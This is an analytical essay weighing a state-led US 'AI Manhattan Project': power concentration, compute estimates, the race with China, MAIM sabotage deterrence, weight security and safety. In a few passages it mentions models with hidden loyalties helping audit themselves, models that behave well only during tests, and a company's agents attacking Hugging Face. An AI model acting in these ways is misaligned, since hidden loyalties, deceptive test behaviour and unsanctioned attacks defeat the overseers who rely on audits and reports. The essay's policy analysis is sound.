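Courts have no troops to enforce their rulings, so they depend on officials to obey them. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills in 1952, he gave them back. A president with a loyal AI workforce could defy such a ruling with help from far fewer people. Legal limits rely on human cooperation that AI might make unnecessary, so a law against misuse would be much stronger if it also required humans to remain in key positions.

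Congress has more direct power because it controls spending. That power would weaken if the project could fund itself through sales. Forethought compares this to oil-rich countries, whose governments often become less accountable because they do not need their citizens' taxes. A statute could send all the project's revenue to the Treasury and require it to request a new budget every year. Legislators would also need people who could explain what they were funding, unlike the congressional leaders in 1944, who could not consult their staff about the bomb. Even then, a Congress controlled by the president's party might choose not to scrutinize the project closely.

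Employees could warn Congress if they were free to speak and enough of them remained. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Current law sets a stricter standard, a "substantial and specific danger". The safety board she proposes would have a legal veto, but it would depend on the project's staff to inform it and carry out its decisions. If AI systems replaced the staff, the board's members might be the only people left on the project and not know what was happening.

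Outside auditors would face a similar problem in a single project. The project's experts and AI systems would have far more expertise in creating and detecting hidden loyalties than the auditors and their systems. The project could audit itself, but a model with a hidden loyalty might be helping with the audit. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that auditors should at least have a right to see the training data, though the result comes from small models and may not hold for much larger ones. A second developer with comparable models would be even more useful to auditors, but there would be no such developer if the project were fully centralised.

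Forethought points out that going from one ruler to an electorate of 100 million increases the number of people represented 100-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion people increases it only about tenfold. On this measure, a coalition of democracies gets most of the benefit of a world vote. But the measure concerns the range of moral views that a project represents, and billions of people would still be left out.

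The coalition's members would also need a way to enforce their votes. Forethought suggests the wartime Quebec Agreement as a model for sharing authority between countries, but Britain had no way to enforce its veto under that agreement and gave it up within five years. Allies that hosted data centres would be in a stronger position, as long as the project could not just move its work back to America.

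Promises can still help. Forethought argues that many people who seize power are opportunists who would not try if they did not already have the means. A rule against giving one person unmonitored access to the best models might therefore prevent an opportunist's attempt, even if a determined plotter could get around it. Breaking a clear public rule also warns everyone else, which is useful if they can still respond.

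The most direct way to keep other people capable is to share the technology. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a leading project could be required to sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. They propose this for a private leader, but a state project could follow the same rule. It could not take back weights it had already sold, but it could stop selling new ones, and the rivals' models would soon be out of date. Congress could make each year's funding depend on continued sales, but it would have to cut off the money at the first refusal, while the rivals were still close enough to compete.

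## Would a state-led AI project be faster, safer or more secure?

Someone who accepts that a state-led project would concentrate power might still want one if it built AI faster, protected it from theft or made an accident less likely. These benefits partly conflict. Guards and vetting slow research, for example, and a project racing to beat China has less time to test its models.

### Speed

A state-led project might be faster mainly because it could pool computing power. Several American companies now train frontier models separately, each with its own share of the country's chips. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that a US project with most of those chips could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 10,000 times the computation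 used to train GPT-4, and 500 times the largest run at the time of writing.

They estimated this in two ways. One starts with the money. They assumed annual spending of $244 billion, or about 0.8% of US output, which was NASA's share at the height of the Apollo programme. (Levin and Maas's figure of 0.4% was for Apollo alone.) Four-fifths of the money would buy chips, and each year a dollar would buy 30% more computing power than the year before. After three years the project would run all the chips for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their maximum speed:

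0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar × 8.64 million seconds × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10^29 operations

The final 2 is there because chips calculate twice as fast at lower precision.

The other method starts with the chips. If Nvidia's sales kept growing on trend, the United States would have the equivalent of 27 million Nvidia H100 chips, enough for about 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. They would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than the 5.7 gigawatts New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho thought the government could supply this power by using gas plants that were already planned and prioritizing the project's orders under the Defense Production Act.

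The estimate covers physical limits and assumes there is enough money and political support. Berg and Ho warn that developers normally test a new scale with smaller runs, which take time no matter how many chips are available. A war over Taiwan could also cut off the supply of chips. And if one training run used most of the country's AI chips, the companies would have few left to serve their customers.

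The money matters less now than it did in 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend about three times Epoch's annual figure in 2026, although only part of that is for training. The 2027 deadline is also harder to meet, because three years of purchases would have had to begin in 2025. To meet it, a project that started today would have to take over chips that companies already own.

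Berg and Ho's estimate for pooling alone is therefore more useful. They think merging the existing computing power, without extra funding, would give the largest project four to five times as much and bring progress forward by about a year. But the country can pool its chips only once, and after that the project's computing power would grow no faster than the supply of new chips.

Bad management could also erase a one-year gain. Forethought's Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and less innovative than several competing ones, because competing companies try different approaches and can copy what works. A single project could fund rival teams, as the Army did when it built two kinds of uranium plant, but dividing the chips among them would lose part of the gain from pooling.

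A state-led project might also lose staff. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that strict security, such as constant surveillance and computers cut off from outside networks, could deter the best researchers. A government could let researchers stay with their current employers under contract, which would solve the problem of lower government pay, but they would still be under surveillance.

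Secrecy slowed the Manhattan Project's work at Hanford, but the Army still had a bomb in about three years, so such delays need not make a state-led project fail. However, Groves did not have to merge several successful companies before he could start. A state-led AI project would probably train a larger model sooner, but it is much less certain to produce better AI sooner, because nobody has measured how much time merging AI companies would take.

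### Would the lead over China grow?

Going faster early could let the United States slow down later. Hadshar and Davidson think the best time to slow down is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes capable of causing a global catastrophe and safety work is especially valuable. A country with a one-year lead could pause for several months at that stage and still be first, which would be impossible with a two-week lead.

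However, China might speed up in response. The table below uses invented numbers to show how much this matters. It gives the months from now until each country has human-level AI. If pooling chips speeds up the United States by eight months, and bureaucracy and departing staff delay it by three, it gets there five months earlier than it otherwise would.

| Invented scenario | US arrives | China arrives | US lead |
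|---|---|---|---|
| Several US companies | Month 30 | Month 38 | 8 months |
| One US project, no Chinese response | Month 25 | Month 38 | 13 months |
| One US project, China saves 3 months | Month 25 | Month 35 | 10 months |
| One US project, China saves 7 months | Month 25 | Month 31 | 6 months |
| One US project, China steals the model after 2 months | Month 25 | Month 27 | 2 months |

If China doesn't steal the model, the American lead grows only if China speeds up by less than the net five months the United States gains. If China speeds up by seven months, the lead shrinks by two months and both countries build transformative AI sooner, which leaves safety researchers everywhere less time. If China does steal the model, the lead depends on security and hardly at all on who had more chips.

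Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that China would speed up and try harder to steal the weights, so the race would intensify. They accept that they could be wrong, for instance if China cannot get enough chips or if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly. China might also try to slow the United States down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan.

China's response depends on what its leaders believe. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, but notes that influential people there seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. Such sceptics would have less reason to respond to a rival's larger model. But a huge American government project might change their minds, because it would show what Washington believed.

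A long lead also doesn't help a government that won't use it to pause. If Congress funds a project to beat China, the project's leaders may find it politically harder to stop than private companies would, even with a longer lead.

Some people doubt that a lead is worth much. An article in Lawfare argues that new weapons have always spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and that AI will spread faster because digital technology is easy to copy. If so, there is no point at which one country has won the competition. That would remove much of the case for a crash programme and much of China's reason to fear one.

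### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an American Manhattan Project for AI would be dangerous because rivals would act against it. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is the founder of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. The argument has four steps.

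1. A country with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. Rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. Frontier AI depends on huge data centres that are hard to hide and on a fragile supply of chips, so a capable state could disrupt it.
4. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage a project that came close to superintelligence, and a country that expected this would have a reason to hold back.

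Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction. A rival would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and eventually wider hostilities. The main trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next.

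A private company could set off the same response, since a rival would care about what the AI could do rather than who owned it. But a government could hardly claim that its own project was an ordinary commercial product.

Critics doubt that rivals could tell when to act. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute notes that AI automates research gradually, so a country can approach the red line in steps that are each too small to justify an attack. A model that gets better at ordinary programming also gets better at AI research. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that countries could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but Abecassis thinks this is circular, because a country needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

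In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work, such as a clear red line and certainty about who attacked. They judge that AI does not meet four of them and might not meet the other three.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact red line. American generals have suggested that a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that in most forecasts a recursion would take months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave time to react. The comparison with the power grid is limited, because everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a rival would have to infer from spying how much of a laboratory's research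 AI was doing.

Critics also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country. Developers can restore a damaged model from a saved copy. Abecassis points out that Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant, probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both down but never stopped them. He acknowledges that the sample is limited.

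Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, add that a country that gives in loses its AI programme anyway, so it might as well take the risk. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even if it only slows a rival, who would have to spend resources on defence and might choose safer methods. This is a reasonable defence of a more modest claim, but it doesn't show that a country would give up if it thought the prize was permanent security and sabotage would only cause a delay.

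It is also unclear whether China would dare to attack. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They suggest that the United States could protect its data centres and threaten massive retaliation. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than relying on MAIM without clear red lines.

Starting a state-led project looks hardly more attractive in the critics' scenario than in the one in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If sabotage slows a project without stopping it, the project loses some of the speed that was supposed to justify it, and the two countries spend years attacking each other's computers. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high and the risk of losing control over AI as moderate in a world where countries restrain each other this way. They rate both risks as high for a US national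 project.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the two assumptions behind a race for superintelligence: that it would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to survive. They argue that if both are true, a race creates three dangers.

The first danger is war, because a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might risk a limited attack to stop it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

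Another is loss of control. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement in AI, because slower improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. A project that expects such an advantage is therefore counting on the pace that leaves its researchers the least time to learn how to control the system.

The last is the concentration of power at home, which could destroy the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

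Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. The payoffs below follow their example for the trust dilemma, and the last column changes one number to turn it into a prisoner's dilemma.

| What the two countries do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
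|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 each | 10 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 1 each |
| Only one races | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other | 12 for the racer, 0 for the other |

Suppose one country thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if 10*p* is greater than 1 + *p*, which is true when *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. So even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country does better by racing even if it is certain the other will hold back, because racing alone is worth 12 and holding back together is worth 10.

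The numbers are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on the value assigned to being the sole winner. Katzke and Futerman set it at 2 because they think a sole winner would still face war, loss of control or dictatorship. Someone who thinks the winner would probably be safe could set it above 10.

They also give an example in which a frightened country would race. Suppose the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers just as bad as the disaster. The United States will then go ahead. By the same arithmetic, an agreement that reduced the 20% to below 10% would make it better to hold back.

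A study publicised by RAND challenges this view most directly. It finds that the race for AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma, because each country might fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive lead. It also considers the possibility that both governments decide the risks outweigh the benefits of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) is closer to Katzke and Futerman's position. It uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

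The weakest part of *The Manhattan Trap* is probably its optimism about inspections. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI by its enormous data centres. But in 2026 several companies are building such data centres for commercial reasons, and Abecassis's point about general-purpose models applies here too. They acknowledge that inspections would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power.

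The argument also applies only to a project whose purpose is to win a race. A government that took over AI development to protect model weights or to slow it down would not need to assume that superintelligence brings military dominance, though it would still have to convince China of its intentions.

Researchers at RAND have suggested making second place less disastrous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry and infrastructure more resilient, so that an attack would achieve less. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. A July 2026 RAND paper argues that a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it handled the risks better. Resilience would be useful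 whether or not anyone is racing, but it would not help much against a rival that could disable nuclear forces.

### Security

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels for AI developers in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest attackers that a developer at that level could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
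|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

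According to Hastings-Woodhouse, RAND found that it may be impossible to stop an attack by a determined state without government help. A company can buy good locks and software, but it has no spies to warn it of an attack and no power to investigate employees as an intelligence agency would.

AI companies do not usually rate themselves on this scale in public. Anthropic came close in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter security standard for its most capable models. The standard was roughly equivalent to SL3. It was meant to protect against criminal groups and most other attackers, but not against states that specifically targeted the company or highly sophisticated insiders.

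Outsiders have been blunter. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most AI companies "remarkably lax", and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, but the published version is redacted, so this claim is hard to check. It isn't needed to support the more modest claim that no company can reliably keep out China's best spies by itself.

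A single project would have a larger security budget and probably access to the government's best protection. It would also leave thieves with one target, whereas if several developers had similar models, a thief would need to steal from only one of them. As a hypothetical example, if each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of having its weights stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft would be 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A single project would be more secure if its own chance of theft were below 41%.

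However, the same project would be a more attractive target, and Hadshar and Davidson expect it to provoke stronger attacks sooner, before its defences were ready. It would have fewer security systems to get wrong, but if it grew larger than all the companies it replaced combined, it would have more employees to bribe and more buildings to guard. They think the project would be harder to steal from but would face more determined thieves, and they cannot say which effect is larger.

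They think centralisation is more likely to keep the weights from criminals and smaller countries than from China, which has the most resources and the strongest reason to respond. The Soviet Union obtained the bomb's design despite the Manhattan Project's security.

The government could also protect several companies without running any of them. It could share intelligence, vet their staff or make a high security level a condition of training a frontier model. Companies might accept the cost because the market is so valuable. Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why this wouldn't work, but they are not security experts and say they could be wrong about this. If only one site could reach SL5, the case for centralisation would be much stronger.

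Better security can also create danger. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which China can keep up if its spies succeed, but may feel it has to attack if they fail. Barnett and Scher see a similar problem with MAIM, which works only if security is good enough to stop criminals but poor enough for rival governments to see each other's progress and interfere with it. A government that wants perfect security therefore cannot also rely on mutual vulnerability to keep the peace. It could reduce this problem by protecting its model weights while letting inspectors see how many chips it has and what it uses them for.

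### Safety

A single project would remove the pressure on American companies to release a model before a competitor does. Anthropic, for example, dropped its promise to pause because a rival might not pause. The project could also apply the same safety rules to every frontier model in the country.

Hadshar and Davidson think this benefit may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation can slow a race between companies. Competition also sometimes improves safety, because companies may publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals. But this incentive works better on problems that customers can see, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice, than on problems they can't, such as a model behaving well only during tests.

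A government project would probably replace commercial pressure with wartime urgency. Officials who delay a model may believe they are risking the country's survival, whereas a company risks only lost sales. Secrecy would increase the danger because fewer outsiders could point out mistakes. When a company failed to notice its agents attacking Hugging Face, Hugging Face could complain publicly. If a classified project made the same mistake on a closed network, only its own staff could notice.

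On the other hand, a state project could stop without going bankrupt. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that its leaders keep the option of abandoning the goal of building AGI quickly, and decide in advance what evidence would make them do so. For example, they could track whether methods for preventing deception keep working as models grow, since failures on larger models would suggest that the problem was getting harder. Barnett and Scher list it as an open research question how a national project would recognise that its strategy had become too dangerous.

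The answer depends partly on how hard advanced AI is to control. If ordinary testing is enough, competing companies under decent regulation can probably manage it. If control takes years of research that nobody can sell, a single project with no domestic competitors is in a better position, as long as it isn't racing a foreign one.

### What evidence could settle

Despite these disputes, Hendrycks and Khoja, Katzke and Futerman, Abecassis, and Wildeford and Delaney all think an unrestrained race for superintelligence could end in war or loss of control. They also think clear red lines and better ways to check on rivals are useful, even where they doubt that MAIM can supply them. None of them thinks a government can start a Manhattan Project and expect its rivals to do nothing dangerous, though Wildeford and Delaney think China might fail to react in time.

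Most of their disagreements are about facts, and some of the evidence could arrive before a government has to decide.

| Disagreement | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
| Would pooling chips save more time than a merger costs? | A trial in which two or three companies share a training run |
| Would China speed up? | Chinese spending and chip purchases after a large US announcement |
| Can several companies reach SL5? | Attempts by government hackers to steal weights from volunteer companies |
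| Could a rival see a recursion coming? | Exercises in which analysts estimate a laboratory's progress from outside, then compare notes with its staff |
| Will AI improve suddenly or gradually? | Measurements of how much faster AI makes AI research |

The last of these may come too late, since a sudden jump would be hard to recognise until it had started. Other disagreements are about values and could persist even if people agreed on every probability. For example, Hadshar and Davidson ask whether it would be better for the United States to have a higher chance of beating China and a higher chance of becoming a dictatorship, or a lower chance of each.
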